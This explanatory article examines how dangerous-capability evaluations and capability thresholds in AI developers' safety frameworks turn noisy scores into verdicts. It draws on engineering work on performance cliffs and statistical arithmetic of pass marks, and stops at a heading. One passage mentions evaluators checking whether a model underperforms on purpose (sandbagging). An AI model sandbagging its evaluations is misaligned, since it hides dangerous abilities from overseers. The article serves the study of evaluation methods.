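# Are Dangerous-Capability Thresholds Performance Cliffs? How Noise and Elicitation Affect the Verdict

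## How a capability test leads to a safety verdict

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm. Evaluators look mostly at help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. AI developers run these tests during training and before release, and government institutes and outside organizations run some of their own. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body of AI developers, covers both the tests and the analysis used to judge risk from their results.

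Test results have consequences because developers tie them to capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, usually described in words, at which a developer or government requires stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares twelve developers' policies and lists such thresholds first among the elements they share. Much of the reasoning behind thresholds is economic. Filters that block dangerous requests also block some harmless ones, and it is expensive to protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. A model too weak to help an attacker needs neither safeguard. A threshold lets a developer delay these safeguards until the model is dangerous enough to justify them, while committing in advance to adopt them then.

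Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published a strict version of this idea in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company paired capability levels with the safeguards they would require, and committed to pause development if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on such frameworks for their AI laws.

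A capability threshold marks the point on a scale of ability above which extra safeguards apply, even though the scale itself may well be smooth. In engineering, a performance cliff is a region where a small change in conditions produces a large change in outcome. Whether capability thresholds create such cliffs depends on the several steps between the wording of the threshold and the final decision.

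### One invented case, step by step

Suppose a developer has adopted this threshold: the model can break into the network of a well-defended company and steal data from it, without human help. (The case and its numbers are fictional.)

Nobody can test that sentence directly, because attacking real companies is illegal and "well-defended" has no standard measure. So the evaluators use a proxy, something measurable that should track what they care about. They build 40 practice networks, each a small simulated company with a secret file on one machine. The model solves a network if it returns the contents of the file. The practice networks have no security staff who might notice an intruder, so a model could do well on them and still fail against a real firm.

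The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways to build the proxy, which take different amounts of work. Evaluators can compare a new model on general benchmarks with an older one that they already consider safe. They can test a single skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, meaning that attackers would fail without it. Or they can simulate a large part of the attack from start to finish, which gives the most direct evidence but takes the most work. The 40 networks fall somewhere between the bottleneck test and the full simulation, though the Frontier Model Forum concedes that the line between the two isn't always precise.

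The next step is elicitation, the prompts, tools, computing budget, repeated attempts and extra training that evaluators use to draw out a model's full ability. In the invented case, the model gets a command line, a scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it act over many steps), two hours per network and one attempt at each. The evaluators chose these settings, and an attacker might choose others. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), evaluators try to use "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" to assess the kind of system people are likely to build with the model. Developers have failed to meet less demanding standards than this. In the update log of its policy, Anthropic (2026) records that some of its evaluations in the policy's first year lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting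 the model to reason step by step. The company judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low.

The model solves 17 of the 40 networks, a score of 42.5%. How far to trust that figure depends on two kinds of error.

Random error is the part of a result that changes from one repeat to the next. A language model's output is partly random, and another 40 networks of the same type would be slightly easier or harder, so a second run might well give 14 or 20.

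Systematic error shifts the score in the same direction on every run. If the two-hour limit cuts the model off in the middle of long attacks, each run scores too low, and averaging a hundred runs reduces the random noise but leaves the average too low.

A confidence interval is a range around the score that allows for random error. Evaluators calculate a 95% interval by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of many repeats of the test. For a score of 17 out of 40, the interval is roughly 28% to 58%, which does not account for systematic error.

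Next, the evaluators compare the score with a pass mark, which is the score (or set of scores) they treat as a sign that the model has reached the threshold or that they cannot rule this out. Here the pass mark is 20 networks out of 40. Security specialists chose it because they guessed that a model unable to solve half of these simplified networks would fail against a real company. Their guess may be good, but the number 20 does not follow from the wording of the threshold, and other specialists could have defended 15 or 25.

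The model is three networks short, but in practice people look at more than the score. They read the records of the failed attempts, and perhaps find that in six of them the model had already taken over the right machine when its time ran out. They also compare it with earlier models and ask outside experts. Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment.

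Their verdict is that the model has reached the threshold, has not reached it, or cannot be shown to be below it. Since 17 is below 20, the strict verdict is "has not reached it". The six near misses could persuade a cautious group to choose "cannot be shown to be below it", and the developer would then add filters against attack requests and protect the weights better before release.

Real assessments follow a similar order. The cybersecurity chapter of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) starts with threat models, then covers the assessment against the company's critical level, elicitation, outside testing and conclusions.

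### Ruling in and ruling out

A success on a capability test is more informative than a failure. If a model breaks into a practice network without cheating, it has the ability to do so, whatever later tests find. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may not have elicited it. The Frontier Model Forum says evaluators should also check whether the model refused the task or underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A score is therefore best read as a lower bound on the model's ability. A low score shows that the model can't do the task only if the evaluators tried about as hard, and about as cleverly, as a real attacker would. Google concedes that other actors may put much more effort into eliciting dangerous abilities than it puts into assessing them, and concludes that its evaluations have to be conservative.

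How hard a proxy test should be depends on whether evaluators want to rule a capability in or out. To rule it in, they want a test at least as hard as the real task. If a model solved all 40 practice networks, a skeptic could still object that those networks lack the security staff a real one would have. To rule a capability out, evaluators want a test that is easier than the real task, or that isolates one indispensable part of it, because a model that fails the easy version will presumably fail the hard one. Bottleneck assessments rely on this reasoning. Evaluators take a low score on such a rule-out test as evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability. A good rule-out test can be nearly useless for showing that a model has the capability.

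Most frameworks rely on ruling out dangerous capabilities, partly because of cost. The Frontier Model Forum sketches a sequence that starts by comparing a model with an older, safe one, which is enough for most systems behind the frontier. Evaluators turn to bottleneck tests only when that comparison fails, and to full simulations when they can find no remaining bottleneck. A simulation may mean recruiting novices and measuring how much better they do with the model than without it, and few developers would want to do that for every release. The other reason is that wrongly leaving out safeguards could do far more harm than adding needless ones, which annoy customers and cost money. Missing safeguards could contribute to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

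Safety verdicts therefore depend heavily on low scores. If a Google assessment indicates that a model has reached none of the company's capability levels, Google deems the risk acceptable for further development and deployment and does not require a safety case. In October 2024, Anthropic began to require an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from its thresholds.

That burden grows as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that "confidently ruling out" its threshold for AI research was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A developer that can no longer rule out a capability may still not know whether the model has it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said only that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. OpenAI's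 *Path to Astra* reported on September 1, after further evaluations, that the model did meet the threshold. A verdict can also move from "below" to "cannot rule out" because evaluators have lost confidence in their tests, even if the model hasn't changed.

### The thresholds in late 2026

The three leading American developers have all revised their frameworks since first publishing them. Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. Google DeepMind uses version 3.1, from April 2026, which was still the newest edition in late September according to *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026). Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of the company's approach in May 2026, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI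 still used the framework to judge Astra in September.

The table gives the main thresholds in shortened form, with Google's wording as Rijo reports it.

| Developer | Weapons | Cyberattacks | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential | No separate threshold | Could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five; or the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation |
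| OpenAI | High: gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | High: among other routes, automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | Critical: a superhuman research agent; or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google | Gives actors with low to medium resources help that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Gives help with high-impact attacks on a severe scale | Automation level: can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost |

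None of the three attaches a test score to these descriptions. The only numbers are in the column on AI research, and they concern costs and speeds outside the test. Anthropic's are the most elaborate. "Double the rate of progress" means two years of normal progress in one year. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, their combined effect grows ninefold, and it would grow 81-fold in a year at the doubled rate. The rate must also be double the fastest pace that Anthropic observed over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. The company says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it revised the wording in both April and July 2026. The condition applies if Anthropic observes *or expects* a doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November the company declared the threshold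 met because of what it expected from future models.

Thresholds described in words leave even more room for disagreement. Two teams could agree on every score but disagree about what "significantly", "meaningful" or "reasonably hardened" means. They could also use different baselines. OpenAI measures the help a novice gets beyond the tools available in 2021, while Google compares against a world without generative AI. For its separate threshold on *novel* chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with nothing better than the best models of 2023. A model only slightly better than those might therefore add a great deal relative to OpenAI's or Google's baseline but very little relative to Anthropic's.

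Anthropic says it gave up tests fixed in advance because they may miss new risks or be stricter than the real threshold warrants, and because its most accurate tests changed so often that having the board approve each one beforehand was impractical. The October 2024 revision that made this change also removed a rule that set elicitation at 1% of computing power. A framework can nonetheless use numerical pass marks. A text published by METR uses benchmark scores as its thresholds, sets them low to err on the side of safety, and describes simple benchmarks as "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities". Developers that leave scores out of their frameworks can still set a pass mark for an individual test, and that mark is easier to change and harder for outsiders to see.

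Companies also differ in how they move from a verdict to safeguards. OpenAI's rule for Critical capabilities is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced what Semafor called a "binary trigger" with more flexible responses. Its thresholds now come with plans for the company itself and industry-wide recommendations that it says it cannot commit to following alone. The same verdict could stop work at one company and lead to a published risk analysis at another.

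In the invented case, the model would have reached the pass mark if it had solved three more networks. The same model could have done so with a lucky run or a third hour per network. Can a slight change in conditions cause a jump in the model's ability, in its score, or only in the verdict?

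## The two kinds of performance cliff in engineering

Engineers faced this question long before anyone tested a language model, because they can't test much of what they build, such as dams, until it fails. When calculations replace tests, a designer needs to know where a small error in the inputs makes a large difference to the result. Katz (2014) studied this problem in *Quantifying "Cliffs" in Design Space*, using two models small enough to work through completely. Katz is a physicist with ties to the US nuclear weapons laboratories, which have relied heavily on computation since the country stopped nuclear testing in the early 1990s.

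Katz sorts the inputs into two groups. Design parameters, *p*, are those the designer sets, usually with high accuracy, such as the thickness of a beam or the energy of a spark. Uncertain parameters, *x*, are properties of materials and processes that the designer has to accept. Experiments can measure some of them with finite accuracy, and there may be others that nobody has noticed. The system's performance, *Y*, depends on both.

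The sensitivity of *Y* to an uncertain parameter is

|∂Y/∂ln x|

which is the change in *Y* for a given *proportional* change in *x*. If the sensitivity is 5, raising *x* by 1% changes *Y* by about 0.05. The logarithm makes units irrelevant, since 1% is the same in meters and in feet. Katz doesn't take the logarithm of *Y* as well, because a design that barely works would then look very sensitive. An engine whose output doubles from a millionth of what it should be to two millionths has changed by 100%, and still doesn't run.

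A cliff is a region of the design parameters where these sensitivities are large. The curve usually bends sharply there too, so an engineer who estimates the effect of a sizable error by multiplying it by the local slope can be badly wrong.

### The gas that may or may not ignite

In the first model, a spark heats a small ball of gas that contains two reactants in equal amounts. The reaction releases heat, which speeds up the reaction. At the same time the ball expands, which thins out the fuel and spreads the heat. The energy released, *Y*, grows at the rate

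dY/dt = Y₀ A C² exp(−E₀/T)

where *C* is the concentration of each reactant, *T* the temperature, E₀ the energy barrier the reaction has to overcome, *A* a rate coefficient and Y₀ the energy of the reaction. The temperature is the starting temperature T₀ plus the heat released so far divided by the volume. The radius grows as 1 + √(Dt), where *D* sets how fast the gas spreads. Katz fixes the constants (E₀ = 10, Y₀ = 30, A = 100, D = 1, and a starting concentration of 1, all in arbitrary units) and varies only T₀, which stands for the energy of the spark.

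The exponential makes the reaction rate very sensitive to temperature. With these constants, burning 1% of the fuel before the ball expands would raise the temperature from 1.70 to 2.00 and more than double the rate. But by time 0.1 the ball's volume has more than doubled, and dilution alone has cut the reaction rate to about a fifth, because the rate depends on the square of the concentration.

When T₀ is low, dilution dominates and only a small fraction of the fuel ever burns, whereas at high T₀ heating dominates and almost all of it burns before the spreading matters. Within either region, changing T₀ barely affects the total energy released. Between them, the energy released rises abruptly with T₀, most steeply at T₀ = 1.70. This is a cliff of the first kind, a narrow range of conditions in which the outcome changes sharply, with little change on either side.

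Every equation in the model is smooth, and the cliff at 1.70 comes entirely from the competition between two gradual processes.

### The copper rod

The second model is a rod of ductile metal that a machine pulls from both ends. Beyond a certain force the rod stretches permanently. As it stretches it gets thinner, so the same force acts on a smaller cross-section, but the metal also hardens. Katz combines the two effects in one formula:

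f = [1 + Y′ε/(ε + ε₀)] / (1 + ε)

Here *f* is the applied force divided by the force at which permanent stretching begins, and ε is the strain, the increase in length as a fraction of the original. The top of the fraction describes hardening and the bottom describes thinning. For pure copper, Y′ is 4 and ε₀ is 0.14. Solving the formula for a few forces gives these values:

| Normalized force *f* | Strain ε | Extra strain per unit of extra force since the previous row |
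|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | – |
| 2.00 | 0.054 | 0.05 |
| 2.50 | 0.112 | 0.12 |
| 2.80 | 0.204 | 0.30 |
| 2.85 | 0.248 | 0.89 |

Hardening levels off while thinning continues, so each addition to the force stretches the rod more than the last one did. Katz calculates that the slope becomes infinite at a force of 2.859 and a strain of 0.2632. Beyond that point the equation has no solution and the rod breaks, even though the model contains no cracks or weak spots. (Solving the published equations again puts the limit at a force of 2.867 and a strain of 0.302, because Katz's formula for the limiting strain contains an algebraic slip. The argument doesn't depend on it.)

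This is a cliff of the second kind, where the outcome changes ever more steeply as the condition approaches a limit, beyond which the outcome is undefined. The gas has an outcome on both sides of its cliff, with a steep but finite slope between them. The rod has an outcome on only one side, because at a force of 3 there is no unbroken rod whose strain could be measured.

The rod gives warning before it breaks. An engineer who took the measurements in the table would see the stretch per unit of force rise more than sevenfold between the third row and the last, and would have good reason to stop. The breaking point also varies smoothly with the properties of the metal, so a small error about the copper makes the predicted breaking point only slightly wrong. But the strain just short of the breaking point becomes hard to predict.

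Designers still have reasons to go near such limits. Some metal parts protect people in a car crash by crumpling, and they absorb the most energy if they deform as far as possible without breaking. Designers may also approach a limit to save weight, material or money. Katz advises avoiding cliffs where possible, even if the calculated performance on them is good enough.

### Why every sensitivity peaks in the same place

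Katz's main finding is that the output becomes much more sensitive to the uncertain parameters at the cliff. In the ignition model, the sensitivity of the energy release to each parameter has a narrow peak at the starting temperature where the output jumps. In the copper model, the sensitivities of the strain to both hardening constants become infinite at the breaking point.

This is less of a coincidence than it sounds. The barrier, the rate coefficient and the speed of spreading all affect the outcome through the same race between heating and dilution. If heating is far ahead, a 1% change in any of them leaves the winner as it was. If the two are nearly level, 1% can decide it. The algebra is short. Suppose that *Y* depends on everything through one combined quantity *g*. Then for every parameter,

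∂Y/∂ln x = (dY/dg) × (∂g/∂ln x)

and the first factor is the same each time. If it has a tall, narrow peak, all the sensitivities will tend to peak there.

Katz concludes that unidentified influences, like the known ones, matter most near a cliff. A designer might check every known source of error, find the combined effect acceptable, and still get poor performance because of an unknown influence that would have been harmless farther from the cliff. The evidence for this extension is two toy models, and Katz says only that it "plausibly" applies to real systems. The algebra suggests that it should hold for unknown influences that act through the same competition as the known ones. A disconnected spark plug does not act that way, and it will stop an engine however far the design is from a cliff. Katz expects a sharp dividing line in any system with interacting processes that can each run away,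 and many systems have such processes.

### When repeats of the same test disagree

Both models are determinate, meaning that identical conditions always give identical results. A determinate system can be very sensitive and still predictable if someone knows the conditions accurately enough. In an indeterminate system, differences too small to measure grow until they change the outcome, as in the weather. Engineers often don't know which kind of system they have.

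Katz added a random disturbance to the ignition model to imitate an indeterminate system. The disturbance starts at a typical size of one part in ten thousand, grows exponentially, and can make the gas spread up to four times as fast. Katz set T₀ to 1.80, just above the steepest part of the cliff, where the results are least predictable. Without the disturbance, 0.71 of the fuel burns at that temperature.

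If the disturbance grows slowly, the fuel burns before the disturbance matters, and the runs give similar results. At a medium growth rate, the disturbance has typically sped up the spreading by only about 12% by the time the fuel would be half burned, but this noticeably affects the final result because the system is so close to the cliff. If the disturbance grows fast, most runs fizzle, but a few happen to start with an exceptionally small disturbance and burn much more of their fuel. An average would therefore describe hardly any individual run.

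Katz mentions laser fusion as a well-measured case of a steep cliff. A later example comes from the National Ignition Facility in California, where lasers compress a capsule of fusion fuel. On August 8, 2021, one shot released 1.35 megajoules of fusion energy. Divol reported in *Dynamics and variability in near unity gain inertial confinement fusion implosions* that four further shots, with inputs as close as possible to the first, released between 0.25 and 0.7 megajoules, at most about half the original yield.

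Divol, Pak and colleagues (2024), in *Thermonuclear performance variability near ignition at the National Ignition Facility*, traced the differences in yield to small variations in the laser pulses and defects in the capsules. When they put the measured asymmetries and impurities into their computer model, it reproduced the yields well. Much of the scatter therefore had measurable causes, and the team drew up stringent specifications for reliable ignition. The facility has become more dependable since. LLNL (2025), the laboratory that runs it, reports that it first achieved ignition in December 2022 and had repeated it ten times by October 2025.

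One test is enough to measure a determinate system's performance to within the accuracy of the test, but an indeterminate system needs many more. Katz estimates that finding an interval that covers 95% of outcomes takes well over 20 tests, perhaps 50 to 100, because rare outcomes are easy to miss. An outcome that occurs in 5% of tests has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 of them, and it takes about 60 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. (Katz's interval describes single outcomes, unlike the interval around an average score, such as the one for 17 networks out of 40.) Away from a cliff, the possible outcomes may lie so close together that a few tests are enough for practical purposes. Near a cliff, where guessing is riskiest for designers, the outcomes are likely to spread widely.

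Brittle materials fit neither kind of cliff. When a brittle material is pulled, its strain rises in proportion to the force until it suddenly snaps. Tiny flaws determine when that happens, so two apparently identical pieces can break at quite different loads. The failure is abrupt, but Katz says it isn't a cliff, because the curve of strain against force doesn't steepen beforehand. Measurements at safe loads, however precise, don't show how close the next piece is to breaking.

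### Gates, margins and uncertainties

The weapons laboratories needed a rule for how far from a cliff is far enough. They had begun to develop one, called quantification of margins and uncertainties, when the agency in charge of them asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, to review it in 2004. Katz took part in the study. *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005) explains the idea with a gasoline engine.

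Engineers usually estimate the effect of an error by multiplying its size by the slope of the curve. That fails near a cliff, because the slope changes too fast. The laboratories therefore treat a critical step as a pass-or-fail gate. In an engine cylinder, the gate is ignition, and once the fuel ignites, the energy released is almost independent of the spark. The threshold, x_th, is the spark energy at which the output just reaches an acceptable minimum. Engineers have to choose that minimum, and Eardley and colleagues admit that the choice is "necessarily somewhat arbitrary".

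If the engine is designed to deliver a spark of energy x₀, and the real spark may fall short of that by as much as *U*, the uncertainty, then the margin *M* is

M = x₀ − U − x_th

This margin is what remains after subtracting the worst expected shortfall. An AI developer would need to reverse the calculation, because the aim is to keep a model's score safely *below* a pass mark. Many engineers define the margin as x₀ − x_th, without subtracting the uncertainty, and readers can easily overlook the difference when someone quotes the ratio M/U as a measure of confidence.

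The National Academies' *Overview* of the method illustrates the second convention with a detonator that fires at 100 volts, give or take 5. The firing system supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin is 50 volts and the total uncertainty is 15 volts, so M/U is 3.3. Under JASON's definition, the margin would be 35 volts and the ratio 2.3. JASON's ratio is always lower by one, so its break-even point is 0 instead of 1.

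The ratio needed depends partly on the stakes. Eardley and colleagues point out that a helicopter engine has to be far more reliable than a car's. It also depends on what *U* means. If *U* is an absolute limit on the error, any positive margin is enough. If *U* is the standard deviation of a normal distribution, a JASON ratio of 2 gives more than 99.8% assurance. But some distributions have long tails, in which extreme values are much more common, as when there is a chance that something is simply broken. If *U* is the half-width of a Lorentzian distribution, which has long tails, the same ratio would leave a failure rate of about 10%.

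The source of the uncertainty also matters. The National Academies report *Use of the QMU Methodology* compares two hypothetical batches of devices. In the first, loose manufacturing means that 90% of the devices work and 10% fail. In the second, the devices are practically identical, but the engineers are only 90% confident that they all work because they don't know a property of the material well enough. Using two devices instead of one raises the chance that at least one works to 99% in the first batch. In the second, the chance stays at 90% because any flaw would affect both devices.

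Diegert, Klenke and colleagues (2007), in *Toward a More Rigorous Application of Margins and Uncertainties*, point out that the ratio's meaning depends on what *U* represents. Under the convention that doesn't subtract *U*, a ratio of 1 corresponds to a reliability of only 84% if all the variation is random and normally distributed. If *U* is instead a bound on what the engineers don't know, any ratio above 1 means that the system should essentially always work. Diegert and colleagues recommend telling decision-makers whether a probability describes a frequency or a degree of belief.

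Katz adds that M/U may be lowest on a cliff, because small errors in the inputs produce large uncertainties in performance there. The ratio is also hardest to calculate there. Eardley and colleagues warn that simulations begin to break down near cliffs, so statistical analysis of their results may add little. The laboratories had still found this breakdown useful, because a simulation that starts to behave chaotically as its parameters change is probably close to a cliff.

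Eardley and colleagues also have doubts about gates. Analysts who use a gate assume that later steps depend only on whether the system got through. If the next step also depends on the margin by which it got through, analysts have to carry the full values forward, which "negates the idea of a gate". Eardley and colleagues call for experiments and simulations to find out when the simplification is valid.

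### Cliff edges in nuclear safety

Nuclear regulators use similar language for accidents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a cliff edge effect as severely abnormal conditions caused by an abrupt change in the state of a facility "following a small deviation in a parameter". Unlike a cliff of the first kind, this doesn't require the plant to be insensitive to the parameter on either side of the jump. SGH's *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* (2024) includes the need for margins large enough to avoid such effects among the lessons of the 2011 Fukushima accident.

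Takada, Itoi and colleagues (2019) argue in *Development of Seismic Countermeasures Against Cliff Edges for Enhancement of Comprehensive Safety* that the accident involved two things. One was a series of physical cliff edges. The earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and emergency diesel generators took over. About an hour later, a tsunami roughly 14 meters high knocked out the generators and the seawater pumps. The operators could no longer remove heat from the reactors, the fuel failed, and hydrogen explosions followed.

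The other was what Takada and colleagues call a knowledge-oriented cliff edge, the point where a theory or a set of data stops being reliable. At such an edge, uncertainty about the physical world jumps, even though the physical world itself may change smoothly. Seismologists believed, based on about 300 years of records, that no earthquake above magnitude 8.5 would strike that region. Simulations of major past earthquakes also showed lower tsunamis near Fukushima than farther north. The plant was well prepared for the shaking that Japanese engineers knew from long experience, but that experience did not include a huge tsunami.

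Such an edge differs from a cliff of the second kind, though the two are easy to confuse because a curve ends in both cases. Once the copper rod breaks, it no longer has a strain to measure. The sea off Fukushima had a definite height throughout, but the evidence for predicting it ran out. More measurements can't produce a strain for a broken rod, but they can extend the limits of knowledge, and Takada and colleagues put experiments and observation first among their countermeasures. They also suggest comparing results from several methods, adding fail-safe devices, and moving slowly and gradually from familiar to unfamiliar conditions. They describe these measures as still conceptual.

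### Three checks for a cliff

Katz's models suggest three checks for any system with adjustable conditions. The first step is to decide which output to examine, since the answers can differ between outputs of the same system. For example, the energy of a spark may rise steadily while the energy released by the fuel jumps.

1. Does the output jump in a narrow band? Change one condition in small steps, starting well below the suspected cliff and ending well above it. A cliff of the first kind has a flat stretch on each side. A slope that is equally steep everywhere isn't one, however inconvenient it may be. If repeated runs disagree, each step needs enough of them to tell a jump from scatter.
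2. Do all the sensitivities peak there? Hold the first condition inside the band, vary the others by the same small proportion, and do the same outside it. If the output jumps because competing processes are nearly level, most of these changes should matter far more inside the band.
3. Is there a limit beyond which no output exists? If the output climbs ever more steeply toward the limit, as it does in the copper rod, this is a cliff of the second kind. If it stays on a straight line until it ends, the system resembles a brittle material, and a smooth record so far is no evidence of safety. And if an output still exists beyond the limit but nobody can measure or predict it, the limit belongs to the instruments or the theory.

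## Why a pass mark makes verdicts near it hard to reproduce

In the invented case, the model's ability and average score might both rise very gradually from one version to the next. The verdict must still jump from "has not reached" at 19 networks to "has reached" at 20, because the specialists set the pass mark there. How much trouble this jump causes depends on how much the score varies when the model hasn't changed.

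### The arithmetic of a pass mark

Call the model's true score μ, meaning the average it would get over an unlimited number of sound tests, and call the pass mark T. Let b be the systematic error and σ the standard deviation, or typical size, of the random error. If the random errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that a single test reaches the mark is

p = Φ((μ + b − T)/σ)

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability: 50% at a distance of 0, 84% at 1 and 98% at 2. Two repeats disagree when one reaches the mark and the other doesn't, which has probability 2p(1 − p).

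Suppose a test has 100 independent tasks, a pass mark of 50% and no systematic error. If a model's expected score is μ, the standard deviation of its score is √(μ(1 − μ)/100), or about 5 percentage points when μ is near 50%.

| True success rate | Chance of reaching the mark | Chance that two repeats disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 4% |
| 45% | 16% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 84% | 27% |
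| 60% | 98% | 4% |

(The exact figure for the middle row is 54%, because a score of exactly 50 reaches the mark.) The row for 55% should worry a developer most, because that model is above the mark, yet about one test in six would score it below. The invented case, with its 40 networks, gives an even less reliable verdict. If the model's true rate were the 42.5% it scored, it would reach the mark of 20 networks in 21% of repeats, and two repeats would give different verdicts a third of the time.

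This is a cliff of the first kind. A model that improves from 20% to 30% almost never gets a different verdict, whereas one that improves from 45% to 55% usually does. Katz's second check also holds, because every influence acts through one quantity, (μ + b − T)/σ. A little more memory or a reworded instruction to the grader is most likely to change the verdict when the score is close to T. This cliff results from the evaluators' choice of T, so it is not evidence that the model's ability jumps.

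*AgentStripes* (2026), which rates AI agents and uses pass-or-fail gates to decide their final grades, shows both the flat part and the steep part. Counting an extra group of capabilities lowered the average score by 3 points but changed none of the 30 final grades, while moving a safety threshold changed 13.

### What more tasks can and can't fix

A longer test narrows the range of true success rates that give unreliable verdicts. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the random error and therefore halves that range. If "unreliable" means that two repeats disagree more than 10% of the time, the range is about 42% to 58% with 100 tasks, 46% to 54% with 400, and 49.2% to 50.8% with 10,000.

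As a test gets longer, the chance of reaching the pass mark rises more steeply, over a narrower range of true ability. At the mark, one extra point of true ability adds about 8 percentage points to that chance on a 100-task test, and about 16 on a 400-task test. With unlimited tasks, the chance would jump from 0 to 100% at the mark. But if a model is exactly on the mark, two repeats disagree half the time, however long the test is.

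That last case matters less in practice, since few models will sit exactly on the mark. The larger problem with very long tests is that they measure how far a model's score is from a pass mark somebody guessed. Even if every repeat puts the model half a point above that mark, we learn very little about how dangerous it is.

Repetition also doesn't remove systematic error. Suppose a model could solve 60% of the tasks, but a short time limit lowers its average score to 45%. On a 100-task test, it reaches the 50% mark in 16% of repeats. On a 1,000-task test, it does so in fewer than one in a thousand repeats, so the longer test gives the same wrong verdict almost every time.

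Tests that many companies rely on have had such errors. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark whose public part has 731 tasks, each requiring a change to real software. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Investigator agents with a human reviewer then judged 200 of them broken, while a separate panel of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation to use it.

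The flaws bias scores in both directions. Some hidden tests require details missing from the instructions, so correct solutions fail. Others barely check the requested feature, so incomplete solutions pass. The best models had passed 80.3% of tasks, but only roughly 70% of tasks were sound, so at least a third of the broken tasks must have counted as passed. Running the benchmark again would reproduce these errors. OpenAI, which says that accurate measurements matter for decisions under its Preparedness Framework, found the flaws by reading tasks and failed attempts.

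### Running the same tasks again, or new ones

An evaluator can repeat a test by running the model again on the same tasks or by writing new tasks of the same type. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes two corresponding kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider set of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they also depend on which questions happened to be chosen, and NIST notes that two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

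The size of the difference depends on how consistent a model is on each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports this for an agent built on GPT-5, a model that OpenAI released in 2025. METR estimated its time horizon, the length of task it would complete half the time, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes of human expert work. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and gave mixed results on the rest. So a 50% success rate near the time horizon is far from a coin toss on every task. ("Always" is a little generous. METR now runs each task six times, and an agent with an 80% chance of success would solve a task six times out of six about a quarter of the time.)

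Suppose a test consists of 100 tasks in those proportions, and the model solves each task in the mixed third half the time. The spread of its scores, measured as a standard deviation, would then be:

| Attempts at each task | Rerun of the same 100 tasks | 100 new tasks of the same type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 points | 5.0 points |
| 5 | 1.3 points | 4.3 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points | 4.2 points |

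Extra attempts at each task make the result much more stable when the same tasks are rerun, but barely more stable when the tasks are new, because the tasks the model always or never solves contribute the same amount each time. If a model averages 55% on a fixed set of tasks like these, two single runs of that set give different verdicts at a 50% pass mark only about 8% of the time. Two evaluators who each wrote their own 100 tasks would disagree 27% of the time about a model with the same overall rate. A successful rerun is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, since a capability threshold concerns real targets and not the particular networks built for the test.

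Public bodies from eight countries and the European Commission jointly tested AI agents, more to study testing methods than to assess the models (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). In the cybersecurity part, they gave two open models ten attempts at each of 79 hacking puzzles from the Intercode benchmark. One model solved 45 of the puzzles (57%) on some attempts but not on others, and the other did so on 39 (49%). That is more inconsistency than METR saw, perhaps because ten attempts give a model more chances to be inconsistent, and perhaps because the models and tasks were different. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then leveled off, roughly in line with the right-hand column of the table.

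Two tests with equal averages can also differ in where their variation comes from. NIST describes two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, but the questions differed in difficulty. On questions about logical fallacies, the models varied more on each question, and there was less variation between questions. The average alone doesn't show that more attempts would help more with the fallacies, while the tables would benefit more from extra questions.

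### Runs that diverge after a few words

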